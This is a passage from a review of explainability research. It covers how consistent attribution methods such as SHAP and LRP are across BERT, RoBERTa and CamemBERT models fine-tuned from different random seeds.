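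Attributions may be more stable across training runs for larger units of text. In *More Than Words* (2021), SHAP gave exactly the same top 25% of sentences in 53% of cases for two BERT models trained on IMDB from different starting points. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that new starting weights had a limited effect on token scores, though the effect was larger for long sentences than for short ones.

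Explanations of two models trained with different seeds can both be faithful even if they highlight different tokens. In "the film is dull and tedious", one model may rely on "dull" and another on "tedious", and a faithful method should then highlight different words. Overlap between seeds therefore measures how far one model's explanation applies to another, and it reflects both real differences between the models and errors by the method.

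Newer work uses far more training runs. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tunes RoBERTa and CamemBERT, a French model, 200 times each. It keeps models whose accuracy doesn't differ significantly and texts on which they all predict the same label, then explains the predictions with LRP. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) had also trained CamemBERT with 200 seeds, on journalistic text. LRP alone can show how much an explanation varies between equally accurate models. Testing whether the ranking of gradient methods holds across training runs would require running several of them on the same models.
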